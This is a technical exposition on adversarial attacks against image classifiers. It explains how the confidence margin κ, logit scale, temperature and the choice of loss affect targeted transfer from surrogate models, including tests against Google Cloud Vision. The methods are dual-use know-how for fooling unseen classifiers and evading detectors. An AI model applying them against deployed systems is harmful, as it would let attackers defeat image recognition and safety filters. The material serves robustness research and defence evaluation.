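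Testing for targeted transfer can rule out mere damage but can't confirm it. If a chosen class transfers far more often than chance, the two networks must respond similarly to the change. If it doesn't transfer, the untargeted successes could still come from a shared weakness. In the example with C's altered weight, the two models have exactly the same boundary for Y, yet the attack targeting C fails on the victim.

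In the study, projected gradient descent on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time with a budget of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual test overstates transfer. But Springer and colleagues got chosen classes to transfer from robust surrogates with the same budget, which damage to the image alone can't explain, so part of the 78.5% probably reflects features that the networks share.

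In another experiment, the surrogate and the victim used the same classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, but different purifiers, programs that try to clean the image first. Examples optimised through one purifier reached their target through eight others in 62.0% to 96.6% of cases, with a budget of 16/255. Examples made on the classifier alone did so in at most 5.8%. The change therefore had to survive the cleaning, but when it did, the target label usually carried over. This would be expected if disagreement between classifiers is a large part of the problem, because the classifier here was the same.

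## Confidence margins: definition, scale and cost

In the last example with two models, the attacker stopped at (5.5, 0), where C led A by only 0.5 on the surrogate, and the victim model classified the input as A. If the attacker had kept raising u until that lead exceeded 1.25, the victim model would also have classified the input as C.

An attacker can choose a minimum confidence margin in advance. This margin is the logit of the class the attacker wants minus the highest logit among the other classes. A high-confidence adversarial example is one that the model misclassifies with a large margin. Attackers want a large margin mainly to fool an unseen model or to get past a detector or a confidence threshold.

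"Margin" also has another meaning in this literature. *MMA Training* (2018) uses it for the smallest change to the input that causes an error, which is the smallest change an untargeted attack needs. It uses "logit margin" for a difference in logits.

### The objective, term by term

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack has a setting, κ, for the margin it should reach. The attack minimises the objective given earlier, with −κ in place of zero:

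‖δ‖₂² + c · max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ)

The difference inside the brackets is the margin with its sign reversed. The second term stops falling once the target leads by κ, or ties for first place if κ = 0. Beyond that point, the attack can lower the objective only by shrinking the change, which moves the input back towards the original, so the attack settles where the margin is κ.

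The weight c sets how much the margin counts against the size of the change. Take B as the target in the five-class example, with κ = 2. Only v needs to change, so the attack minimises

v² + c · max(4 − 2v, −2)

For c up to 3, the minimum is at v = c. With c = 1, the label is still Y. With c = 2.5, the label is B, but B leads by only 1. With c = 3, B leads by 2, and a larger c gives the same result. The search for c must therefore count an attempt as successful only if the margin reaches κ. If it accepted any change of label to B, it would end at a c just above 2 with a margin close to zero, whatever the value of κ.

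On a real network, a large c can make the result worse, because the first steps increase the margin with little regard to the size of the change. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on handwritten digits with κ = 0, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. Their rule was to use the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, this gave a change within 5% of the best one found for any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

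Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, extend this attack with a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and they also write out the untargeted form of the margin term:

max(logit of y − highest logit among the wrong classes, −κ)

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still defines the untargeted margin as the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the correct class's logit, and counts a tie as a success.

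The untargeted form requires some wrong class to lead the correct class by κ, but not necessarily to lead the other wrong classes. At (5, 0) in the five-class example, A and C both score 8 and Y scores 4. The untargeted margin is 4, but the targeted margins for A and C are both zero, and the classifier gives each of them a probability just under 50%. So once κ is above zero, the untargeted goal is no longer the union of the targeted ones. Any input that reaches a targeted margin of κ also reaches an untargeted margin of κ, but an input can have a large untargeted margin without the model giving high confidence to any one wrong class.

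### The largest margin within a budget

An attacker can also fix the budget and maximise the margin, instead of fixing the margin and minimising the change. This approach is older than κ. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, studied two-class detectors that compute a score g and flag an input as malicious unless g is negative. A defender can stop an attack that only just makes g negative by moving the threshold slightly, so the researchers made g as low as possible within a maximum distance from the original input.

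They tested this on a detector that classified PDF files by how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing content can corrupt the file. With a threshold that flagged 0.5% of harmless files, a linear detector missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The researchers allowed up to 50, so the attack could keep lowering the score long after the file had evaded detection.

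An input can be misclassified by a large margin without looking much like the target class. When Biggio and colleagues changed a handwritten 3 so that a classifier reliably labelled it a 7, the result only weakly resembled a 7. They also warn that a very low score may come from a region where the classifier had hardly any training data, so a different classifier might not give the same result. To address this, they add a term that draws the input towards known legitimate examples, though the attacker then usually has to make more changes to reach the same score.

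Biggio and Roli later extended the method to more than two classes, using the losses described earlier. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) calls these maximum-confidence attacks, in contrast to minimum-distance attacks.

If both searches were perfect, fixing κ and fixing the budget would give the same trade-off between margin and size of change. With B as the target, κ = 2 requires a change of 3, and a budget of 3 allows a margin of 2. Over a batch of inputs, however, an attack with a fixed κ produces equal margins but changes of different sizes, and it fails on inputs where it cannot reach that margin. An attack with a fixed budget produces whatever margin each input allows.

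### From margin to probability

Under softmax, a target class with a margin of κ is e^κ times as probable as the runner-up. That is about 150 times for κ = 5 and 22,000 times for κ = 10.

The target's own probability also depends on the other classes. With m classes, each of the m − 1 others is at least κ behind, so

probability of t ≥ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) · e^(−κ))

The probability is this low only if all the others are tied. It is highest when one rival is exactly κ behind and the rest have almost no probability, and then it approaches 1 / (1 + e^(−κ)). For a margin of exactly κ, the limits are:

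| κ | Lowest, 10 classes | Lowest, 1,000 classes | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.7% | 88% |
| 5 | 94% | 13% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 95.7% | 99.995% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 99.9998% | over 99.9999% |

The same κ thus guarantees much less on ImageNet than on handwritten digits. To be sure of a probability p, the attacker needs

κ = log((m − 1) · p / (1 − p))

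For p = 90%, this is 4.4 with ten classes and 9.1 with a thousand.

In practice the probability is often well above the minimum. In the five-class example, κ = 2 guarantees at least 65%, but the smallest changes that reach this margin give 79% for A, 84% for B and 88% for C and D. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) used five values of κ from 0 to 4 and obtained examples with confidence from about 50% to over 90%. A confidence near 50% at κ = 0 means that the target and one other class shared almost all of the probability.

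For larger κ, the probability hardly changes. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a κ of about 10 could give almost 100% confidence in the adversarial class. The average confidence peaked at a κ of about 1,000 but didn't rise consistently with κ. This may be because the search sometimes fails when κ is very large, as Chen and colleagues found with their own attack.

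### What a margin costs

For a classifier with linear logits, the lower bound on the cost of a target needs only one change, which is to add κ to each gap:

cost of t at margin κ ≥ the largest value of (z_k − z_t + κ) / ‖w_t − w_k‖₂ over all k ≠ t

Each extra unit of margin over a rival costs at least 1 / ‖w_t − w_k‖₂. It is cheap if moving the input separates the two logits quickly and expensive if they rise together. In the five-class example, the exact L2 costs are:

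| Target | Cost | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + κ, up to κ = 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | out of reach |
| B | 2 + κ/2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 + κ | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| D | 2 + κ/3.5 | 2 | 2.29 | 2.57 | 3.43 |

A is the easiest class to reach, but its margin can't exceed 2. Raising u increases A's lead over Y but reduces its lead over C. At u = 3, A scores 6 while Y and C both score 4, and moving u in either direction from there reduces the margin. The probability of A peaks at about 79%, so an attacker who needs the classifier to answer A with 90% confidence can't succeed, however large the change. On a real network, a class that closely resembles another may have a similar limit. Every target on every image also has a limit, because pixel values can't go beyond black and white, which keeps the logits within a finite range.

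The class that requires the smallest perturbation also depends on κ. It is A up to κ = 1.4, where A and D both require a perturbation of 2.4, and D for larger κ. An attacker who wants an error with a margin above 1.4, in any class, should therefore target D, even though the boundary with A is nearest.

A gradient attack could easily miss this, because the untargeted loss first pushes the input almost entirely towards A. With a budget of 3, moving towards A gives a lead of 2 over Y, while moving towards D gives a lead of 3.5. The best-case target at κ = 0 may therefore change at a higher κ. To find out, the attacker has to repeat the attack on every class with the new κ.

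Ge, Chau and colleagues (2018) give some idea of how large these changes are on images in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*. They chose an upper limit on the L2 change for each dataset, because a person can see what the attack is trying to do if the change is too large, and then looked for values of κ that kept the examples within that limit. The first column below gives the average size of a targeted change on an undefended network at κ = 0.

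| Dataset | Mean L2 change at κ = 0 | L2 limit | Largest κ used within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.12 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 | 1.0 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 100 |

On MNIST, an extra distance of roughly 0.9 was enough for a margin of 15, while on CIFAR-10 a slightly smaller extra distance was enough for a margin of 100. The two networks' logits may be on different scales, so the larger margin doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 images were easier to misclassify with confidence.

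### The same κ on different models

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so the classifier makes exactly the same decisions. But it multiplies every margin by that number. The costs of reaching κ = 2 in the five-class example become:

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of Y at the start | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.6% | out of reach | 12 | 25 | 7.71 |
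| 1 | 72.0% | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.06 |

All three versions have the same decision boundaries and require the same perturbation sizes at κ = 0, but at κ = 2 the first looks much more robust than the last. A κ chosen for one model therefore can't be used by itself to judge how demanding the goal is on another.

Defensive distillation causes a similar change of scale. It divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, during training but not afterwards, and the network compensates by learning larger logits. With a temperature of 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) rose from 5.8 to 482, a factor of 83. The L2 change needed to reach a random target on MNIST rose by only a quarter. A given κ is thus a far smaller lead on the distilled network, relative to the usual size of its logits.

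Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks with random targets. With κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's attack and the *EAD* attack both succeeded almost every time on nearly all the networks. Raising κ lowered the success rates and increased the size of the changes. At κ = 40, the success rate on MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network designed for phones, was close to zero. Yet this network was one of the most vulnerable in the study when measured by the size of the change needed to reach a target.

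Su and colleagues explain that the range of the logits differs between networks, so a fixed gap is harder to reach on some of them for reasons unrelated to robustness. They conclude that success rates at a large κ can't be used to measure robustness. Someone who compared the 18 networks only at κ = 40 might have recommended MobileNet as secure.

Adversarial training also shrinks margins. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) measured the gap between the two highest logits on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, using ResNet-18 networks trained with and without it. The adversarially trained networks had significantly smaller gaps, many close to zero and few above 5. An attacker who sets κ = 5 against such a network therefore requires a larger margin for a wrong class than the network usually gives its top class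 on an unaltered image.

A large κ is probably harder to reach on an adversarially trained network, because its logits are on a smaller scale and it is harder to fool. The ordinary networks had larger gaps but classified no images correctly under attack, while the adversarially trained ones classified 41.5% correctly. Gap size is therefore a poor way to compare the robustness of different models. Within an adversarially trained network, though, Seguin and colleagues found that a large gap for an image was a strong sign that the network would classify it correctly under attack.

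The scale can also change while a single network is being trained. In the same study, ordinary training first raised the highest logit on all the training images. A margin of κ = 10 may therefore be much harder to reach on an earlier saved version of a network than on a later one.

Attacks without a κ can also depend on the logit scale. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) multiplied a network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. This didn't change the network's decisions on unattacked images, but it clearly changed the accuracy measured under projected gradient descent. The paper's own attack, which doesn't depend on the scale, gave stable results.

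### Probability thresholds

The most obvious alternative to κ is to require a minimum probability, such as 90%. This is the right measure when the attacked system applies a probability threshold, like the face-recognition system described earlier that rejects any identification below 0.85. A probability also accounts for the number of classes.

Stating the required confidence as a probability instead of a logit margin doesn't solve the problem of scale. In the five-class example, three classifiers that make identical decisions give Y probabilities of 27.6%, 72.0% and 99.995%. Requiring a probability of 90% is therefore just as sensitive to the scale of the logits as requiring κ = 2.

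Probabilities also become uninformative near 100%. With ten classes, margins of 20 and 40 both give a probability that 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. Rounding can also make gradients vanish, as it did on Carlini and Wagner's distilled network, where most of the wrong classes' probabilities were rounded to zero. Biggio and colleagues met a similar problem with neural networks that output a single probability of malware. For many malicious files, this output changed so little with the input that gradient descent could hardly begin.

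A loss based on probabilities can still work well near a boundary. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a probability margin as the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. Its gradient combines the gradients of the untargeted loss on the correct class and the targeted loss on the strongest wrong class, each weighted by the probability of its class. The researchers tested 29 adversarially trained networks and report that an attack using this loss consistently outperformed the other individual attacks.

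This result doesn't make the probability margin a good replacement for κ. Xie and colleagues only needed a wrong label, so their attack could succeed without going far past the boundary. The networks were also adversarially trained, and if their logit gaps were as small as those Seguin and colleagues measured, their probabilities would rarely have been close to 0 or 1. The probability margin levels off at 1, after which it gives almost no guidance to an attacker who wants a very large margin.

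Because probability margins level off, they can also mislead analysis. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) uses logit margins to measure how difficult each training image is for a network, because probability margins, which always lie between −1 and 1, can make difficult images seem rarer than they are.

### Normalised margins and equal distances

Dividing the margin by another difference between logits makes it independent of the logits' scale, since multiplying all the logits by a constant changes both differences in the same proportion. The loss in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, but the result then also depends on the third-highest logit. At the start of the five-class example, Y leads A by 1 and B by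 4, so its normalised lead is 0.25. If B's logit were 2.5 instead of 0, the normalised lead would be 0.67, although Y would still lead A by 1.

Another option is to divide κ by the network's median margin on unaltered images that it classifies correctly. A scaled κ of 2 would then mean twice the lead that the network normally gives a correct answer. This would cancel a uniform change of scale, such as the one in the five-class example. But the required margin would depend on the choice of test images, and it would be small for networks that are unsure of most of their answers.

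Ge and colleagues suggest attacking each defence with several values of κ, grouping the examples by the size of their L2 change, and comparing defences only within the same group. This avoids choosing one κ for all models, and rescaling the logits no longer favours one model, provided that the range of κ is wide enough for each. The comparison still depends on how well the attack searches, because a poor search produces a larger change for the same margin and puts the example in the wrong group.

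## How margins affect transfer

A margin on the surrogate helps an attack transfer because the victim can score the classes somewhat differently and still predict the target class. In the example with C's altered weight, any lead above 1.25 was enough. The attacker usually can't work out this threshold for a real victim, because it depends on how far the two models' logits differ.

### A sufficient margin

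Suppose that, at the changed input, the surrogate's logit for each class differs from the victim's by at most d. If the surrogate's margin for the target t is larger than 2d, the victim also gives the label t.

To prove this, note that the victim's logit for the target is at most d lower than the surrogate's, and its logit for any other class k is at most d higher:

g_t ≥ z_t − d and g_k ≤ z_k + d

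Subtracting gives

g_t − g_k ≥ (z_t − z_k) − 2d

The lead z_t − z_k is at least the margin for every k, so the right-hand side is always positive and t has the highest logit on the victim. A threshold below 2d would fail for some pairs of models, because the target's logit could be d lower on the victim and the runner-up's d higher.

The same argument applies to the untargeted goal. If some wrong class leads the correct class by more than 2d on the surrogate, it also leads on the victim, so the victim misclassifies the input. In the five-class example, A and C tie at (5, 0), with logits 4 above Y's. A victim whose logits are all within 1 of these must misclassify the input, but it could label it either A or C.

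An adversarial example can also transfer with a margin smaller than 2d. If C's weight is 1.8 on the victim, only C's logit differs between the models at (u, 0), so d = 0.2u. The surrogate's margin is u − 5, which exceeds 2d when u > 8.33. But the victim already classifies the input as C when u > 6.25, because A's logit is the same on both models and the surrogate's margin therefore only has to exceed d.

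### Why d is seldom known or small

The attacker can't compute d without the victim's logits, and an attacker who has those logits can check the label directly instead of using the condition.

The disagreement can also grow as the attack continues. In the example, each unit of u adds 1 to the margin and 0.4 to 2d, so the margin eventually exceeds 2d. If C's weight on the victim were 1, C would stay 5 behind A no matter how much u increased, and no margin on the surrogate would be large enough for the attack to transfer.

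The attack probably makes d larger, because it searches for an input to which the surrogate gives an unusually high target logit. Part of that logit may come from details of the surrogate that no other model shares. Two models could therefore agree closely on ordinary images and still disagree on adversarial ones.

A difference in scale can make d very large even when two models agree on every label. If the victim's logits are ten times the surrogate's, D scores −22.25 on the surrogate and −222.5 on the victim at (5.5, 0). That makes d about 200, although both models label the point C. Dividing all the victim's logits by 10 removes the difference without changing any label. The condition therefore holds with the smallest d that any such rescaling gives, but the attacker can't find that d without seeing the victim's logits.

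### A guarantee across many victims

The 2d condition concerns one victim. A theorem in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* gives a lower bound on the share of victims that assign the target label to a given image. It assumes an ideal classifier whose probabilities reflect what the image really shows. Let γ be the ideal classifier's probability for the target minus its highest probability for any other class. Let D be an upper limit on the victims' average divergence from the ideal classifier, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far two lists of probabilities differ. If γ is positive, then

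share of victims that answer t ≥ 1 − 2D/γ²

One way to derive this is to consider a victim that outputs a label k other than t. The victim's probability for k is at least as high as its probability for t, while the ideal classifier's probability for t is at least γ higher than for k. The differences between the two classifiers' probabilities for t and for k must therefore add up to at least γ. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence between the classifiers is then at least γ²/2. If the average divergence is at most D, the share of victims that diverge this much from the ideal classifier is at most 2D/γ².

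With D = 0.05, the bound guarantees transfer to at least 88% of victims at γ = 0.9 and 60% at γ = 0.5, but it gives no guarantee at γ = 0.3.

This theorem gives little support to the usual practice of raising κ on a surrogate. Nobody can observe the ideal classifier, and a large margin on the surrogate doesn't imply a large γ. If a change is too small for people to notice, the ideal classifier would presumably still give the correct label, in which case γ is negative and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem is better suited to images that actually contain something of the target class.

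### Two networks trained on separate data

Carlini and Wagner tested whether a larger margin κ improves transfer. They split the MNIST training digits in half, trained one network on each half, and made adversarial examples on one network with κ from 0 to 40. The transfer rate to the other network rose roughly linearly up to κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%.

The surrogate's probability for the target class would have predicted this rise poorly. With ten classes, κ = 10 already guarantees a probability of at least 99.96%, so almost all of the improvement between κ = 10 and κ = 20 came after this probability was close to 1.

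The two networks had the same design and were trained on the same kind of images, so they probably disagreed unusually little. Raising κ also made the changes to the images larger, because Carlini and Wagner set no fixed limit on their size. Their test therefore doesn't separate the effect of the margin from the effect of larger changes.

When the second network was defensively distilled, the transfer rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. The distilled network's larger logits alone can't explain this, because scaling the logits doesn't change which label a network gives. Distillation presumably also moved the boundaries between classes, so the two networks agreed less.

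Carlini and Wagner recommend testing defences in general by making high-confidence examples on an unprotected model and checking whether they fool the protected one. This works even if the defence hides its gradients, because the attack never uses the protected model's gradients. But the tester needs to try large values of κ. Someone who stopped at κ = 20, which was enough to fool the ordinary network, would have concluded that distillation gives some protection, but that protection disappears at κ = 40.

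### Using the whole budget

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* uses maximum-confidence attacks because earlier work had found that high-confidence examples transfer better. It then derives what else affects transfer, starting from a linear approximation of the victim's loss. For a change of L2 length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss rises by about

ε × (length of the victim's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two gradients)

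If the gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the attack does as much damage as one made on the victim. If they are 60 degrees apart, the cosine is 0.5 and the attacker needs twice the budget for the same effect.

The surrogate's margin doesn't appear in this formula. A maximum-confidence attack gains from using all of ε. Between two attacks that both use the full budget, a larger margin on the surrogate helps only if it comes with a direction that suits the victim better. (On a strongly curved loss, the formula may fail for large changes.)

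The paper tested this with classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images to train each surrogate and another 5,900 to train each victim. It compared simple and complex versions of several kinds of classifier. Simple models were typically better surrogates, because their loss varied less when the training images changed. An attack on a complex surrogate can end at a point where the loss is high only because of the particular images the surrogate was trained on. A large margin at such a point would do little to help the attack succeed on another model.

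### Where cross-entropy stalls

On ImageNet, the choice of loss determines whether the margin keeps growing. Cross-entropy's derivative with respect to the target's logit is the target's probability minus 1, so it shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, the derivative's magnitude is 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.0025 at 6 and 0.00005 at 10. The logit loss is minus the target's logit, so its derivative is −1 at every margin.

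In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the logits of 50 adversarial images during attacks on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the target class's lead over the 20 other classes with the highest logits grew quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off, after which the logits of the target and these other classes fell together. Under the logit loss, the target's logit and its lead both kept rising, although the other classes' logits also rose considerably.

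The usual explanation, that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, is incomplete because the attacks take steps of a fixed size and use only the sign of each slope. They also use momentum, a running sum of past gradients, and rescale each gradient before adding it. Shrinking every slope by the same factor would therefore give the same steps, unless the slopes became so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

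A change in the gradient's direction may explain more. Weng and colleagues show that the cross-entropy gradient widens the gap between the target's logit and each rival's in proportion to that rival's probability. If one rival's logit is 4 higher than another's, it gets about 55 times the weight. The attack then works almost entirely against the strongest rival, even though the victim model may predict one of the others.

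### Three hundred steps instead of twenty

Most earlier studies of targeted transfer used at most 20 steps, which hid much of the difference between losses. Zhao and colleagues ran up to 300 steps with an L∞ budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. They combined momentum with two techniques against overfitting: the random resizing of DIM, and smoothing of the gradient across neighbouring pixels. From ResNet-50, the targeted transfer rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps were:

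| Victim | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9%, 39.4%, 42.6% | 29.3%, 63.3%, 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 17.3%, 27.3%, 30.4% | 24.0%, 55.7%, 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4%, 3.8%, 4.1% | 3.0%, 7.2%, 9.4% |

On DenseNet-121, the two losses were 2.4 percentage points apart after 20 steps but 29.9 points apart after 300. They did equally well on the surrogate, so someone who looked only at the surrogate would have seen no reason to run more steps or change the loss.

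Extra steps helped only with random resizing. Without resizing, the transfer rate stayed poor even with momentum or gradient smoothing. The logit loss also didn't make up for a bad surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, logit-loss attacks transferred to DenseNet-121 in 5.3% of cases after 300 steps, compared with 2.9% for cross-entropy.

The choice of loss mattered least when the surrogates resembled the victim. Zhao and colleagues attacked several surrogates at once, some of them similar in design to the victim. After 100 steps, cross-entropy reached the target in 87.7% of cases on average and the logit loss in 88.1%. One would expect such a small difference if similar networks disagree less and a smaller margin is enough.

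In another test, the researchers started from random noise and did not limit how much the attack could change it. The resulting images showed visible patterns of the target class, and those made with the logit loss transferred to VGG-16 in 74.2% of cases, compared with 54.1% for cross-entropy. They conclude that targeted transfer depends on meaningful features that different networks share. If so, a high target logit helps transfer partly because the attack has to add real features of the target class to reach it.

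### Softening the probabilities

Weng and colleagues kept the cross-entropy loss but divided every logit by a temperature T before computing it. With T = 5, a margin of 20 counts as 4, so increasing the margin further still improves the loss. The weights on rival classes also become more even. A rival whose logit is 4 higher than another's gets 2.2 times the weight instead of 55 times.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the targeted transfer rates after 300 steps were:

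| Loss | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7% | 29.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7% | 53.9% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 66.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 66.4% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 63.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 72.3% | 61.9% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 62.4% |

Dividing a surrogate's logits by a temperature T doesn't change its decisions, but it can change the transfer rate by tens of percentage points. An ordinary cross-entropy attack may therefore transfer poorly just because the surrogate's logits are large.

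At high temperatures, the results approach those of the logit loss, and Weng and colleagues explain why. When T is very large, all N classes have a probability of about 1/N. The gradient with respect to the features in the network's last hidden layer is then about

−(w_t − average of all the classes' weights) / T

Here w_t is the list of weights that turns those features into the target's logit. The average is close to zero in practice, so the gradient is approximately −w_t/T. The logit loss has the gradient −w_t, which differs only by a factor of T, and a method that uses only the gradient's signs ignores that factor.

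The best temperature depends on the surrogate. For attacks transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, T = 5 gave 6.9%, T = 20 gave 11.1% and the logit loss gave 11.6%. To avoid choosing T, Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by the gap between the two highest ones. Once the target has the highest logit, its normalised margin is exactly 1, which keeps its probability below 73%, so the gradient can't vanish. This version reached 76.5% on DenseNet-121 from ResNet-50 and 12.0% on ResNet-50 from VGG-16.

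A third version minimises the angle between the image's features and the target's weights. It reached the target in 77.2% of cases when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and in 82.4% when combined with T = 5. From VGG-16 to ResNet-50 it succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, which the researchers could not explain.

Temperature also helps when the attacker trains a separate network to generate the changes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, training this generator with T = 5 instead of ordinary cross-entropy raised its targeted rate on VGG-19 from 70.4% to 86.7%. But in tests with another image transformation, the logit loss, T = 5 and the normalised margin all stayed below 2% on two adversarially trained networks.

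### Low-ranked targets

The choice of loss matters most for targets that the model considers unlikely. Zhao and colleagues varied the target's rank on the unchanged image, from the 2nd class (the most probable wrong one) to the 1,000th. Weng and colleagues repeated the test from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121:

| Loss | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Zhao and colleagues | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% |
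| Cross-entropy, Weng and colleagues | 77.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 7.0% |
| Logit loss, Zhao and colleagues | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 52.8% |
| Logit loss, Weng and colleagues | 83.7% | 83.2% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 52.4% |
| Angle | 92.4% | 89.1% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 89.0% | 87.8% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 62.5% |
| Normalised margin | 87.4% | 81.7% | 61.3% | 51.6% | 43.1% | 23.0% |

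The two studies' results are within two percentage points of each other for the logit loss but differ by 12 to 23 points for cross-entropy. Neither paper explains the cross-entropy discrepancy, so the exact size of cross-entropy's disadvantage is uncertain. In both studies, though, performance drops far more with cross-entropy than with the logit loss as the target's rank falls.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, testing only the 2nd-ranked class as the target would have favored cross-entropy, but the logit loss succeeded about twice as often as cross-entropy when the target was the least-likely class.

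### A commercial image service

Both groups also sent adversarial images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose model they could not inspect. They used four networks at once to make the adversarial images from 100 images that the service had recognised before alteration. The service returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. They counted a targeted success if the target, or a class with a similar meaning, was anywhere in the list, and an untargeted success if the correct class was missing.

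With the logit loss, Weng and colleagues reached the target on 16% of images and removed the correct class on 51%. Zhao and colleagues had found 18% and 51%. Cross-entropy also removed the correct class on 51% of images in their test, but it reached the target on only 7%. The logit loss therefore improved the targeted success rate without changing the untargeted one.

With T = 5, the rates were 15% and 53%. With only 100 images, a difference of one to three points could easily be due to chance, so this test can't show whether temperature scaling beats the logit loss.

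A targeted success is usually also an untargeted success, but here a list that includes both the target and the correct class counts as a targeted success and an untargeted failure. The 16% therefore need not all be among the 51%.

### Margin or target logit?

Weng and colleagues conclude that a larger margin improves transfer. Zhao and colleagues had reached a different view after comparing the logit loss with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which raises the margin directly. An early version of their paper reports that Carlini and Wagner's loss did 20% worse on average than the logit loss with ResNet-50 as the source model. In the later version, they tried several values of κ and found the logit loss better than all of them. Raising κ generally helped up to a point, then made the results worse. They suggest that lowering the other classes' logits is unnecessary and may limit how high the target's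 logit can rise.

The losses differ in which rivals they push against, which may reconcile these findings. For each class k, let d_k be how much smaller the target's lead over k is on the victim than on the surrogate. The victim answers t exactly when

z_t − z_k > d_k for every k other than t

The attacker doesn't know which class has a large d_k, so a good attack builds a lead over many classes. Carlini and Wagner's loss increases the target's lead over one rival at a time, whichever is strongest on the surrogate. Cross-entropy at T = 1 does nearly the same once one rival's logit is well above the others'. At T = 5 or 10, it increases the lead over many rivals at once. The logit loss raises the target's logit, which increases its lead over every class whose logit doesn't rise as much.

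A targeted attack that ignores the rival classes can overshoot the target class's region. In the five-class example with A as the target, an attack using the logit loss keeps increasing u until it reaches the budget limit. C overtakes A beyond u = 5, so with a budget of 6 the attack ends at (6, 0), where C scores 10 and A scores 9. An attack that maximises the margin would stop at u = 3, where A leads by 2.

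Weng and colleagues designed the normalised margin loss to keep the margin growing, yet it reached the lowest-ranked target less than half as often as the logit loss. This result is harder to explain if only the margin matters. A direct test would compare examples with the same target logit but different margins, and examples with the same margin but different target logits.

In practice, the choice between these losses affects targeted transfer much less than changing the surrogate or mixing in features from other images. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, averaged targeted success rates over 16 networks, including the surrogate. From ResNet-50, the logit loss gave 34.8%, T = 5 gave 37.3% and the normalised margin gave 37.1%. Their own loss, which also accounts for the spread of the logits, gave 37.8%. Replacing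 the surrogate with a slightly robust ResNet-50 raised the logit loss's rate to 55.7%. Mixing in features from other images raised it to 58.2% with the ordinary surrogate.

### Lower rates in the 2026 benchmark

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the logit loss reached 22.8% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, and Weng and colleagues' attack reached 21.9%. Zhao and colleagues had measured a much higher 62.7% for the logit loss on the same pair. On Inception-v3, however, the logit loss did better in the benchmark (19.4%) than in Zhao and colleagues' study (9.4%), so a general weakening of the attack doesn't explain the drop on VGG-16.

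In the benchmark, attacks using the logit loss also often failed to reach the target class on the surrogate. The newer ResNet-50 weights may be one reason. The loss may also have raised other classes' logits along with the target's, as in the example with A and C, since Weng and colleagues saw rivals' logits rise considerably over many steps.

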